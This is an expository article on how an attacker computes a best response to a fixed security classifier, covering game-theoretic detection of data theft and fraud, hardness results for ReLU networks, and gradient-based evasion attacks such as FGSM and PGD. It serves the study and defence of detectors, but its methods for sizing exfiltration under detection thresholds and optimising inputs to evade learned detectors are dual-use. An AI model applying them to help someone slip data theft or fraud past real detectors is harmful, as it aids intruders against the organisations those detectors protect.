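# Computing an attacker's best response to a fixed classifier: global optimisation and gradient-based attacks

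## The attacker's problem and the game it belongs to

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. Security teams use classifiers to separate malicious events from ordinary ones, such as fraudulent payments from real purchases, or stolen data leaving a network from routine uploads. The attacker behind a malicious event can change it, and an attacker who knows the deployed classifier can look for the input that serves them best. Game theorists call this input the attacker's *best response*. To find it, the attacker solves an optimisation problem, maximising their gain over all possible inputs with the classifier held fixed.

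Data theft is a simple example. An intruder inside a company network wants to send out as much data as possible, and a detector raises an alarm when outgoing traffic looks suspicious. Real intruders plan around such alarms. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists about twenty groups, campaigns and tools that limit the size or rate of their transfers. The group APT28 has split stolen archives into pieces smaller than 1 MB, and LuminousMoth has split files to get past a 5 MB limit. The detector is easy to evade if it measures only transfer size and the attacker knows the limit. The best transfer is much harder to find when the detector uses several measurements and a classifier learned from data.

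### The attacker's utility

Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, set the problem up as follows. Each event is a point x in an n-dimensional *feature space*, whose coordinates are the measurements that the classifier receives, each with a lower and an upper bound. The classifier c assigns to every point a detection probability c(x) between 0 and 1, the chance that the defender inspects the event. An attack at x that escapes inspection earns the attacker a reward R(x), which is never negative, and an attack that the defender catches earns nothing. The attacker's expected utility is therefore

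u(x) = (1 − c(x)) R(x),

and a best response is a point where u is as large as it can be. For data theft R(x) grows with the volume sent, and c(x) usually grows with it too, so the attacker has to trade one against the other.

Petrova and colleagues also consider a detector that can't separate the attacker's traffic from the user's. In their example, an attacker uploads a 100 MB file through the Dropbox account of a user who rarely uploads anything. The detector adds up all uploads within each hour, so it receives the sum of the attacker's traffic and the user's. The formula for u keeps its form if c(x) is replaced by its average over everything the user might be doing at the time, but the attacker needs more computation to evaluate it. This change causes more difficulty for the defender than for the attacker, as the end of this section explains.

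To keep the presentation simple, Petrova and colleagues assume that every attack corresponds to a point in the feature space, and every point to an attack that someone could carry out. This makes the space convenient to search, but the assumption can allow impossible attacks. In their case study, the attacker hides data in DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into addresses, and the features include the queries' total length and total entropy (roughly, how random the text looks). A batch of queries with almost no characters cannot have high entropy, so part of the feature space corresponds to no possible traffic. A maximum over the whole space may therefore be higher than a real attacker can achieve, but never lower, because the space includes every real attack.

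### Three related objectives

Many researchers who study attacks on classifiers look for ways to alter a particular input x₀, such as a photograph or a loan application. Let d(x₀, x) be the distance from x₀ to an altered input x, or the cost of changing x₀ to x. Three objectives are common.

- **Smallest change.** Minimise d(x₀, x) over all inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, describe the classic evasion attack in these terms.
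- **Largest loss within a fixed distance.** Maximise the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, over all x with d(x₀, x) at most some radius r.
- **Reward minus a cost of moving.** Maximise f(x) − d(x₀, x), where f(x) is +1 if x gets the desired label and −1 otherwise. This is the usual model in strategic classification, the study of people who adjust their data to obtain a favourable decision.

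The last of these reduces to finding the smallest change within a budget. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) points out that winning the label raises f by at most two, so no applicant gains from a change that costs more than that. An applicant therefore looks for the lowest-cost change that wins the label, and makes it only if it costs less than two. For a linear classifier and straight-line distance, there is a simple formula: the applicant moves at right angles to the decision boundary until reaching it, provided it is near enough. No such formula exists for classifiers in general, and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), by the same researchers, uses the budgeted version as the starting point for an approximate search.

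The fixed-distance objective limits the size of the attacker's change and maximises the loss within that limit, whereas the smallest-change problem minimises the size of the change needed to flip the label. If the loss reaches a known level exactly when the label flips, the size of the smallest change is the smallest radius at which the maximum loss reaches that level.

Petrova and colleagues' utility has no starting point x₀, because a data thief cares only about how much data a transfer carries, not how far it is from some original transfer. The formula can still express an objective that depends on distance from x₀. If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and R(x) = max(2 − d(x₀, x), 0), maximising u selects the accepted input with the smallest d(x₀, x), provided that this distance is less than 2. This is the strategic applicant's choice. Search methods therefore carry over between these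 objectives more easily than results do, because a distance in pixel values cannot be converted into gigabytes of stolen data.

### A maximum that the attacker cannot reach

Šilhavý (2019), in *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*, a master's thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, reduces data theft to one dimension. The detector measures only the size x of a transfer, between 0 and 10 GB, and the reward is the size itself, R(x) = x. The defender picks a threshold t and flags every transfer of size t or more. The attacker's utility is then

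u(x) = x if x < t, and u(x) = 0 if x ≥ t.

Suppose t = 4. A transfer of 3.9 GB earns 3.9 and one of 3.99 GB earns 3.99, but a transfer of exactly 4 GB earns nothing. Whatever size below 4 the attacker chooses, the size halfway between it and 4 is better, so no best response exists. The utility still has a *supremum*, the smallest number that no transfer's utility exceeds, which here is 4. If the defender flagged only transfers larger than 4 GB, the attacker could send exactly 4 GB and attain the maximum.

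The jump at t causes this. A continuous function on a closed and bounded region always attains its maximum, but a discontinuous one may not. The difference hardly matters to the attacker, since real data come in whole bytes and a transfer one byte under the limit is good enough. It does matter for the theory, because a game with such jumps may have no equilibrium. One remedy is to accept as a best response any point whose utility is close enough to the supremum. For continuous features, Roussillon and Loiseau instead assume continuous payoffs and allow the defender only detection probabilities that change at a limited rate from point to point, which rules out jumps.

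### The defender's side

So far the defender can set t = 0 and flag everything, which leaves the attacker with nothing. As Šilhavý notes, the game becomes interesting only when it includes ordinary traffic, which the defender wants to let through. Petrova and colleagues require that the average of c(x) over benign events not exceed a *false-positive limit* φ. Another option is to penalise the defender for each false alarm. Roussillon and Loiseau show that, in their model, this leads to much the same game, because the attacker's choice does not affect the penalty.

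With a limit in place, the game is *zero-sum*, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender wants the classifier that minimises the attacker's best result while respecting the limit. Once the defender has committed to a single classifier, its *exploitability* is the attacker's best result against it, which is the largest value of u(x). The term is also used for a pair of strategies in a game, where it means how much the players could gain by switching to true best responses.

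Suppose benign transfers are either 3 GB or 5 GB, equally often, and φ = 0.5. A detector that gives a definite yes or no to each size can flag only one of these sizes. Its best choice is to flag 5 GB and allow 3 GB, so the attacker can send about 3 GB undetected.

The defender can do better by being unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's options, for example over several classifiers. Suppose the defender draws classifier cᵢ with probability pᵢ for each event. The attacker has to settle on a single x before knowing which classifier will judge it, so the expected utility is a weighted sum over all of them:

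u(x) = Σ pᵢ (1 − cᵢ(x)) R(x) = (1 − Σ pᵢ cᵢ(x)) R(x).

The right-hand form shows that a mixture acts on the attacker like one classifier whose detection probability is the weighted average. In general, the attacker cannot find the best response by considering only one member of the mixture. For example, if the thresholds are 4 GB and 6 GB, each with probability one half, a transfer just under 4 GB always gets through and earns nearly 4, while one just under 6 GB gets through half the time and earns nearly 3 on average. The attacker should therefore stay under the lower threshold. If the higher threshold is 9 GB instead, a transfer just under it earns nearly 4.5 on average, so the attacker should choose the larger transfer.

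Mixing helps the defender because the draw is secret. If the attacker could see whether the threshold was 4 or 6 before acting, the average haul would be nearly 5 instead of 4. Petrova and colleagues prove that, in general, the exploitability of a mixture of two classifiers is never higher than the weighted average of their separate exploitabilities. Mixing can also help in strategic classification. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an even mixture of two classifiers has a lower error risk than any single deterministic one. The gain comes from people who can game either classifier alone but not both together.

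How much the attacker knows also determines which solution concept fits. In a *Nash equilibrium*, both players choose at the same time, and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-equilibrium, neither can gain more than ε by doing so. In a *Stackelberg* game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it before responding. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) distinguishes two versions of commitment, one where the attacker observes the configuration the defender is running and one where the attacker observes only the probabilities with which the defender chooses it. Randomising protects the defender only in the second version.

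Petrova and colleagues use the Stackelberg view, in which the attacker knows the detection probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The choice between the Stackelberg and Nash views matters less in zero-sum games of this kind. Roussillon and Loiseau find that the defender's Nash strategy also minimises the worst-case loss, which is what a defender who commits first would want. Under either view, the defender needs to know what a best-responding attacker would get.

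### The optimal detector in closed form

When the defender can observe the attacker's point directly, there is a formula for the best detector. Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker to a utility of at most V. Then (1 − c(x)) R(x) ≤ V must hold at every point, which rearranges to c(x) ≥ 1 − V/R(x) wherever R(x) is positive. Inspecting more often than this requires would only add false alarms. The cheapest detector that does the job is therefore

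c(x) = max(1 − V/R(x), 0).

At any point x whose reward R(x) is at least V, an attack escapes with probability V/R(x) and earns R(x) when it does. Its expected utility is therefore exactly V, so the attacker is indifferent among all such points. Where the reward is below V, the detector never inspects, and the attacker earns only R(x).

The defender must still choose V. A lower V means more inspections and more false alarms, so the defender wants the lowest V that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit φ. Petrova and colleagues find it by bisection. They start with the interval from 0 to the largest possible reward, check the false-positive rate at the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the answer. For rewards up to 10, fourteen halvings determine V to within 0.001.

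In the example with benign transfers of 3 and 5 GB and φ = 0.5, the average of 1 − V/3 and 1 − V/5 must equal 0.5, so V = 1.875.

| Transfer x (GB) | Detection probability c(x) | Attacker's expected utility (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.875 | 0 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0.8125 | 1.875 |

With the same rate of false alarms, the attacker's gain falls from about 3 GB under the best yes-or-no detector to 1.875 GB. The defender can implement this using only random thresholds. Roussillon and Loiseau draw a number s uniformly between 0 and 1 and flag x whenever c(x) ≥ s. Here, that means using a size threshold of V/(1 − s), with a new s drawn each time.

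The indifference argument goes back to Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. Their attacker chooses from a finite set of attacks and has a different payoff, keeping the reward even when detected but incurring a fixed penalty k. This suits a publisher of fake news, who has already collected the advertising money before anyone intervenes, but not a spammer whose message never arrives. Indifference then requires R(x) − k c(x) = V, so the detection probability rises linearly with the reward, c(x) = (R(x) − V)/k. Petrova and colleagues adapted the argument to continuous features and to an attacker who loses everything when caught, and added the false-positive limit.

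Roussillon and Loiseau's formula covers both cases. If the attacker gains A(x) from an undetected attack and loses B(x) from a detected one, the optimal detection probability is (A(x) − V)/(A(x) + B(x)), or zero where that is negative. When B is zero, this reduces to 1 − V/R(x). They apply this version to a public set of 284,807 card transactions, with the amount as the only feature and a fraudster who gains that amount if the payment goes through. When blocking a genuine payment costs the bank 0.6 per cent of its value, the detector flags a payment of 700 euros with probability of about 0.9. At a cost of 7.4 per cent, the probability drops to about 0.1. The formula then gives the fraudster an expected gain of roughly 70 euros per attempt at the lower cost and 630 at the higher.

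In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker's behaviour is constrained even when the attacker is indifferent between attacks. Dritsoula and colleagues show that, wherever detection is possible but not certain, the attacker in their model must choose attacks in proportion to how often normal users produce the same pattern. Otherwise the defender would have a reason to change the detector. An attacker who merely responds to a fixed detector can choose any point on the plateau.

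A best response to this ideal detector is therefore easy to find, since u equals V wherever the reward is high enough. A detector learned from data only approximates the formula. If its detection probability at such a point x is too low by δ, the attacker's utility there is V + δR(x). A shortfall of 0.01 at a reward of 10 adds 0.1 to the utility, and the same shortfall adds more where the reward is higher. To find a best response to a learned detector, the attacker has to find where δR(x) is largest.

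The formula also fails when ordinary traffic mixes with the attack, as in the Dropbox example, because the defender observes only the total and cannot tell which reward the attacker was seeking. The detector must then be computed iteratively. The double oracle algorithm builds a small game by repeatedly adding each player's best response, and Petrova and colleagues train a neural network against an attacker who keeps adapting to it. Both methods must repeatedly call a *best-response oracle*, a procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response to the current classifier or mixture.

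## Why the best response is hard to compute

The difficulty of finding a best response depends on the shape of the attacker's utility. For some classifiers, a one-line formula gives the best response, but for neural networks in general, no known algorithm always finds it in a reasonable time, even if the attacker has a full copy of the network.

### Linear and concave cases

Suppose the attacker wants to raise a linear score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and each feature has its own lower and upper bound. The features don't interact, so the attacker sets each one to its upper bound if its weight is positive and to its lower bound if its weight is negative. If the attacker can move each feature by at most ε from a starting point x₀, the same reasoning gives

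x = x₀ + ε·sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0. A limit on straight-line distance gives x = x₀ + ε·w/‖w‖ instead, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, because the score rises fastest in the direction of w. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the first formula moves x₀ by (0.1, −0.1) and raises the score by 0.7. The second moves it by (0.06, −0.08) and raises the score by 0.5.

Concave utilities are also easy to maximise. A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs above the graph. A *local maximum* is a point better than all points near it, and a *global maximum* is at least as good as every allowed point. If a concave function is higher at another point, moving towards that point immediately leads uphill. Every local maximum is therefore global, so an attacker can climb from any starting point and stop at the first peak.

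The utility u(x) = (1 − c(x)) R(x) is seldom concave, but its logarithm, which peaks at the same points, sometimes is. For example, logistic regression, a standard method for simple detectors, sets c(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a linear score. Then log(1 − c(x)) = −log(1 + e^z), which is concave. If the reward is the number of gigabytes sent, log R(x) is also concave, and so is log u(x), the sum of the two. For a detector that catches a 5 GB transfer half the time, with c(x) = 1/(1 + e^(5−x)), the only peak is at about 3.93 GB, where the attacker's average reward is 2.93 GB.

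A mixture of two such detectors can lose this property. With the previous section's mixture of thresholds at 4 and 9 GB, the attacker's utility has two peaks, one just under each threshold. Two steep logistic curves at those thresholds would produce the same shape. An attacker who starts with a small transfer and increases it as long as the utility rises would stop near 4 GB and miss the better option near 9 GB.

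### When the decision boundary is locally straight

Neural networks are not linear, but many are close to linear in a small region around a given input. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a game that treats this approximation as exact. The classifier labels x by the sign of a score f(x). The attacker adds a shift a of length at most ε to the input. At the same time the defender adds a shift v, also of length at most ε, without knowing the original input. The score after both shifts is

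f(x) + ∇f(x)·a + ∇f(x)·v,

where the gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f at x. The attacker's term does not contain v. Whatever the defender does, the attacker should push the score towards the opposite sign as fast as possible, with a = −ε sign(f(x)) ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. This is the *fast gradient method*, and it takes only one gradient computation.

Pal and Vidal prove that this attack is a best response to every defence in their game. It also forms a Nash equilibrium with a defender who draws v at random from the shifts that protect the largest share of inputs.

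The proof requires that no input lie within 2ε of a bend in the decision boundary. A large network can have so many bends that the bands of width 2ε around them cover much of the space. Pal and Vidal consider the requirement reasonable for networks with piecewise linear output, because the bends themselves occupy no volume. Their experiments don't show whether it holds, since they measure accuracy on a linearised version of the classifier. For pairs of handwritten digits, the one-step attack lowered that accuracy from 99.9 to 53.3 per cent, and the equilibrium defence raised it to 71.2 per cent.

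### Attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete

Without the linear assumption, the best response can be harder to compute. A *ReLU network* is a neural network that combines linear maps with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so its output is piecewise linear. Finding its maximum is at least as hard as solving 3SAT, a logic problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. 3SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that proposed solutions are quick to check and that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves every 3SAT formula quickly.

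Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, convert any 3SAT formula into a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its output is

f(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(1 − tⱼ(x), 0),

where tⱼ(x) adds up the three entries of clause j, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The first sum reaches its largest value, n/2, only when every xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. At such a point the second sum equals the number of clauses that fail. The maximum of f is therefore n/2 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and lower if none does.

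In the formula (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄), setting all four variables to false leaves the first clause unsatisfied, so f = 2 − 1 = 1. Setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies all three clauses and gives f = 2, the maximum. The number of assignments to try grows from 16 with four variables to more than 10³⁰ with 100.

An attacker with utility f could use a best-response oracle to solve 3SAT, and the oracle would not have to be exact. If no assignment satisfies the formula, f never exceeds n/2 − 1, because rounding any x to the nearest point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates at least one clause. If rounding moves the three variables in that clause by distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, the first sum falls short of n/2 by at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and the clause subtracts another max(1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃, 0), for a total of at least 1. The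 *optimality gap* of a search is the difference between the true maximum and the value of the input it returned. A search with a gap always below 1 could therefore be used to distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3SAT. An algorithm that always achieved at least 1 per cent of the maximum would show whether the maximum is above zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

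*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses a similar construction for the evasion problem. The attacker starts at the centre of the unit cube and must decide whether any input within distance ½ in each coordinate gets a different label. The network gives the centre the label 0. It gives any other point the label 1 exactly when rounding its coordinates to true or false satisfies the formula, so a successful attack gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) note in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* that finding the smallest successful change is also NP-hard for ensembles of decision trees.

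### Whether few features make it easy

The networks in these proofs have one input per logical variable, while a detector may have only three or four features. Having few features makes the problem easier if the network is also shallow. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit divides the feature space along a flat surface, and the network is linear between these surfaces. An attacker can list all the linear pieces and maximise over each one by solving a linear program, which takes little time. With 50 hidden units, there are at most 20,876 pieces for three features, but there can be more than 13 billion for ten.

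For a network with ℓ layers, at most n units per layer and d input features, Froese and colleagues show that this enumeration takes time on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial in the problem size. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in general, under a standard assumption about how long 3SAT takes to solve.

Depth appears in the exponent alongside the number of features, and depth alone is enough to make the problem hard. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. They encode a true-or-false assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. Successive layers read the digits and test the clauses. Each layer of four units can cut every interval into as many as five, so twenty layers could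 produce about 95 trillion pieces on a line. The same researchers show that the problem takes polynomial time with one unit per layer.

### Finding robust weights is harder still

An attacker asks whether an input with a certain property exists. A defender who wants a robust network asks whether some choice of weights gives every input near x₀ the same label as x₀. Marro and Lombardi prove that the defender's question is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even when the network has to be robust at only one input. A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if it would be in NP for a computer that could also answer any NP question in a single step. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP.

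In the proof, the weights encode one group of logical variables and the inputs encode another. Robust weights exist exactly when some setting of the first group makes a formula false for every setting of the second. If the conjecture is right, robust training would not be easy in the worst case even with an oracle that instantly returned the exact best response.

A defender can reverse this order of difficulty by acting when an input arrives instead of during training. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack searches around each incoming input and rejects it if a nearby input has a different label. Running this search exactly is NP-hard, but an attacker who can change an input by more than the search radius must find an input whose whole neighbourhood has the wrong label, which is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

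### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems describe the hardest networks of each size. A detector trained on company traffic may not be one of them, because its weights weren't chosen to encode a logic problem. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they choose networks without considering how likely those networks are to arise in practice. They would like results about typical networks, but such proofs need assumptions about the training data and are very difficult outside special cases. In their own tests on small image classifiers, a pool of fast attacks overestimated the smallest successful change by less than 5 per cent on average, which is encouraging for attackers.

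Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even with only one hidden layer, and also when every weight and bias comes from a set of three values. A small enough network is easy, though. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the attacker fixes which units are on, they can find the best input for that combination with a linear program. Twenty units allow about a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but three hundred units allow more than 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check.

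Finding a best response is also different from proving that it is one. An attacker may find the global maximum on the first attempt without knowing it, and does not need to know. But a defender who wants to know the classifier's exploitability has to prove that no better input exists. The hardness of the general problem therefore matters more to the defender, since a quick search can succeed on most networks without guaranteeing its result on any of them.

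### Searching with function values alone

Some attackers can only submit inputs and observe the results, and some search methods use only this information even when the weights are available. The number of evaluations they need has a lower bound that does not depend on any conjecture. Suppose the feature space is the unit cube in n dimensions, and the attacker knows only that the utility is *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most Lh if no coordinate changes by more than h. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that guaranteeing a result within ε of the optimum takes at least on the order of (L/2ε)ⁿ evaluations.

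The proof uses an opponent who chooses the utility function during the search. Divide the cube into pⁿ small cubes with sides of length 1/p. The opponent answers zero at every point the attacker evaluates. If the attacker makes fewer than pⁿ evaluations, including one at the point finally chosen, at least one small cube contains no evaluated point. The opponent places a peak at the centre of that cube, with the utility falling at rate L to zero at the faces. This is consistent with every earlier answer. The faces are 1/(2p) from the centre, so the peak has height L/(2p). The attacker's point is worth zero, so the optimality gap is also L/(2p). This is larger than ε whenever p is smaller than L/(2ε), and taking the largest such p gives the bound.

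A plain grid search comes close to matching this bound. If the attacker evaluates the centre of every small cube, every point is within 1/(2p) of some centre in each coordinate, so the value at the best centre is within L/(2p) of the optimum. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 10ⁿ evaluations, or about a thousand for three features and ten billion for ten.

Choosing the evaluation points more cleverly cannot beat this rate in the worst case. Evaluations that return zero give no hint of where the peak is, and the gradients there are zero too. Choosing points at random doesn't help much either. If the opponent hides the peak in a small cube picked at random, N evaluations find it with probability at most N/pⁿ. For a utility that jumps, like the one with a sharp threshold in the previous section, no finite L exists, so the grid's guarantee no longer holds.

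### A worked example

A small example makes these differences concrete. A detector measures the size x of a transfer, between 0 and 8 GB, and computes the score

s(x) = ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6).

This is a ReLU network with three hidden units. The score stays at zero up to 2 GB, rises to 2 at 4 GB, falls back to zero at 6 GB and rises to 2 again at 8 GB. A detector might learn this shape if an ordinary nightly backup were about 6 GB. The attacker's utility is

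u(x) = x − 2s(x).

This fits the payoff that Dritsoula and colleagues use, in which a caught attacker keeps the reward but incurs a penalty. Here the detection probability is s(x)/2 and the penalty is 4. The utility is linear between the following points.

| Transfer x (GB) | Score s(x) | Utility u(x) | Shape of u at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | lower end |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | local maximum |
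| 4 | 2 | 0 | minimum |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | global maximum |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | upper end |

An attacker who starts below 4 GB and moves uphill in small steps stops at 2 GB with a utility of 2. One who starts above 4 GB stops at 6 GB with a utility of 6. If the starting point is chosen uniformly at random, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average utility is 4, two-thirds of the maximum.

If the attacker uses ten separate channels, each with its own copy of the detector, and its total utility is the sum across channels, then every combination of 2 GB and 6 GB across the channels is a local maximum. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these, with total utilities from 20 to 60. An ascent from a uniformly random start ends at a utility of 40 on average. It reaches 60 only if all ten coordinates start above 4 GB, which has a one in 1,024 chance.

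To guarantee coming within 1 of the maximum on this problem, a method that uses only the Lipschitz constant, which is 240 after rescaling to the unit cube, would need on the order of 120¹⁰ evaluations, or about 6 × 10²⁰. But the coordinates do not interact, so an attacker can optimise them one at a time. Holding nine fixed and trying 120 evenly spaced values for the tenth comes within 0.1 of its best value. Repeating this for each coordinate takes 1,200 evaluations and comes within 1 of the maximum. If the attacker knows where the bends are, five values per coordinate are enough, and 50 evaluations find the exact maximum.

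The number of local maxima is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how hard a problem is. Without its clause terms, for example, the 3SAT network's f is the sum of |xᵢ − ½|, which has 2ⁿ local maxima, all equally good and easy to find. The clauses make the problem hard because each one depends on three variables. A change that satisfies one clause can violate another, so the attacker can no longer choose each coordinate separately.

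## Gradient-based search for the best response

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute the gradient of the utility u, which is its slope in each feature. For a neural network, one backward pass through the layers gives all the slopes. This takes about as much computation as evaluating the network a few times, however many features there are. A *gradient-based attack* uses these slopes to move from one input to a better one, and repeats this until it finds no improvement nearby.

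### Projected gradient ascent

The basic method repeats the update

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η∇u(x_k)),

where η is the step size and P is a projection that returns any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. One run goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting point x₀, such as a real event or a random point in the feature space.
2. Compute the gradient ∇u(x_k) at the current point.
3. Move by η times the gradient.
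4. Project. If each feature has its own bounds, this means setting any feature that has passed a bound back to that bound. If the limit is a distance r from an original input, it means pulling the point straight back to distance r.
5. Stop when u has almost stopped rising or the budget of steps runs out, and return the best point visited.

The utility u(x) = x − 2s(x) from the previous section has slope 1 below 2 GB, −1 from 2 to 4 GB, 3 from 4 to 6 GB, and −1 above that. With η = 0.25, a run from 3 GB moves through 2.75, 2.5 and 2.25 to the lower peak at 2 GB. A run from 5 GB moves to 5.75, overshoots the higher peak at 6 GB by going to 6.5, and returns to it through 6.25. Neither run settles, because the slopes don't shrink near a bend. Software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at its bend as zero, so the second run cycles through 6.75, 6.5, 6.25 and 6 indefinitely. An attack that returned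 its last point instead of its best one could lose up to 0.75 in utility.

Attacks of this kind predate the current interest in neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used one to disguise malicious PDF files. Their attack moved a fixed distance along the gradient at each step and projected the point back whenever it was too far from the original file. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) later reduced the search to a single step, x₀ + ε·sign(∇L(x₀)), where L is the classifier's loss. This is the previous section's formula for a linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, used one such step to raise the error rate of an undefended digit classifier from 2.6 to 98.3 per cent, shifting each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

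In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues instead took many smaller sign steps and projected after each one. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent (PGD). The name says "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

### The pull between reward and detection

Most attacks on image classifiers have no reward term. A data thief's utility is u(x) = (1 − c(x))R(x), and the product rule gives

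∇u = (1 − c)∇R − R∇c.

The first term points towards more reward, weighted by the chance of evading detection. The second points away from detection, weighted by the reward. A thief who followed −∇c alone would usually end up sending nothing, because the smallest transfers are the least suspicious.

For the earlier detector, with c(x) = 1/(1 + e^(5−x)) and R(x) = x, the reward term at 3 GB is 0.88 and the detection term is 0.31, so the utility rises by 0.57 per extra gigabyte. At 5 GB the terms are 0.5 and 1.25, so the utility falls by 0.75 per extra gigabyte. The terms are equal at the peak found earlier, about 3.93 GB. At any such point inside the bounds, ∇R/R = ∇c/(1 − c), so here sending 1 per cent more data would lower the chance of escape by about 1 per cent.

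### Replacing a yes-or-no decision with a smooth score

If the detector outputs only yes or no, c(x) is 0 or 1 and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The gradient of u is then ∇R where the detector raises no alarm and zero where it does. Against a detector that flags transfers of 4 GB or more, an ascent from 1 GB in steps of 0.25 GB reaches 3.75 GB with nothing in the gradient to indicate the threshold. The next step lands on 4 GB, where the utility and the gradient are both zero, so the ascent stays there.

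Most classifiers compare a continuous score with a threshold, so Biggio and colleagues attack the score. The attacker could replace the jump at the 4 GB threshold with the smooth curve c(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x−4))), where a larger k makes the curve steeper.

| Steepness k | Transfer that maximises the smooth utility | Slope of the smooth utility at 8 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 GB | −0.12 |
| 10 | 3.64 GB | −3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
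| 100 | 3.94 GB | −2 × 10⁻¹⁷¹ |

With the gentlest curve, the attacker sends about a fifth less than the almost 4 GB that is really possible. With the steepest, the attacker loses little, but an attack that starts at 8 GB has almost no slope to follow. A common compromise is to start with a gentle curve and steepen it during the search.

A poor smooth stand-in can also change which peak the attacker finds. With the earlier mixture of thresholds at 4 and 9 GB, the true utility has two peaks, worth nearly 4 and nearly 4.5. With k = 1, the stand-in has a single peak at about 6.7 GB. A transfer of that size earns about 3.4 on average, less than either true peak.

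The standard training loss, cross-entropy, has the same problem. It is −log p for a classifier that gives the correct class probability p. Suppose one altered image gets a probability of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of nine others. The classifier is right, and the loss is 1.66. Another altered image gets 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a wrong one, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image and fail. Maximising the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score avoids this problem, because that difference is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

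### L-BFGS-B: using curvature

Projected gradient ascent uses the slope but not how fast the slope changes. L-BFGS-B also estimates this curvature by comparing gradients at successive points. BFGS stands for the method's inventors (Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno), L for limited memory and B for bounds.

The method minimises f = −u. After each step it records the move s = x_{k+1} − x_k and the change in gradient y = ∇f(x_{k+1}) − ∇f(x_k). It looks for a curvature matrix B that satisfies Bs = y, meaning that the matrix reproduces the change just observed. The update

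B_new = B − (Bs)(Bs)ᵀ/(sᵀBs) + yyᵀ/(yᵀs)

achieves this while preserving much of what earlier steps revealed. For an image with 3,072 values, B would have 9.4 million entries. L-BFGS-B instead keeps only the last few pairs of s and y, and computes what it needs from them. Ten pairs take up 61,440 numbers.

Each iteration builds a quadratic model of f from the gradient and the estimated curvature. The method follows the projected gradient path on this model to decide which features to hold at their bounds, then minimises the model over the others. It then searches along the line from the current point to the resulting point until f has fallen enough.

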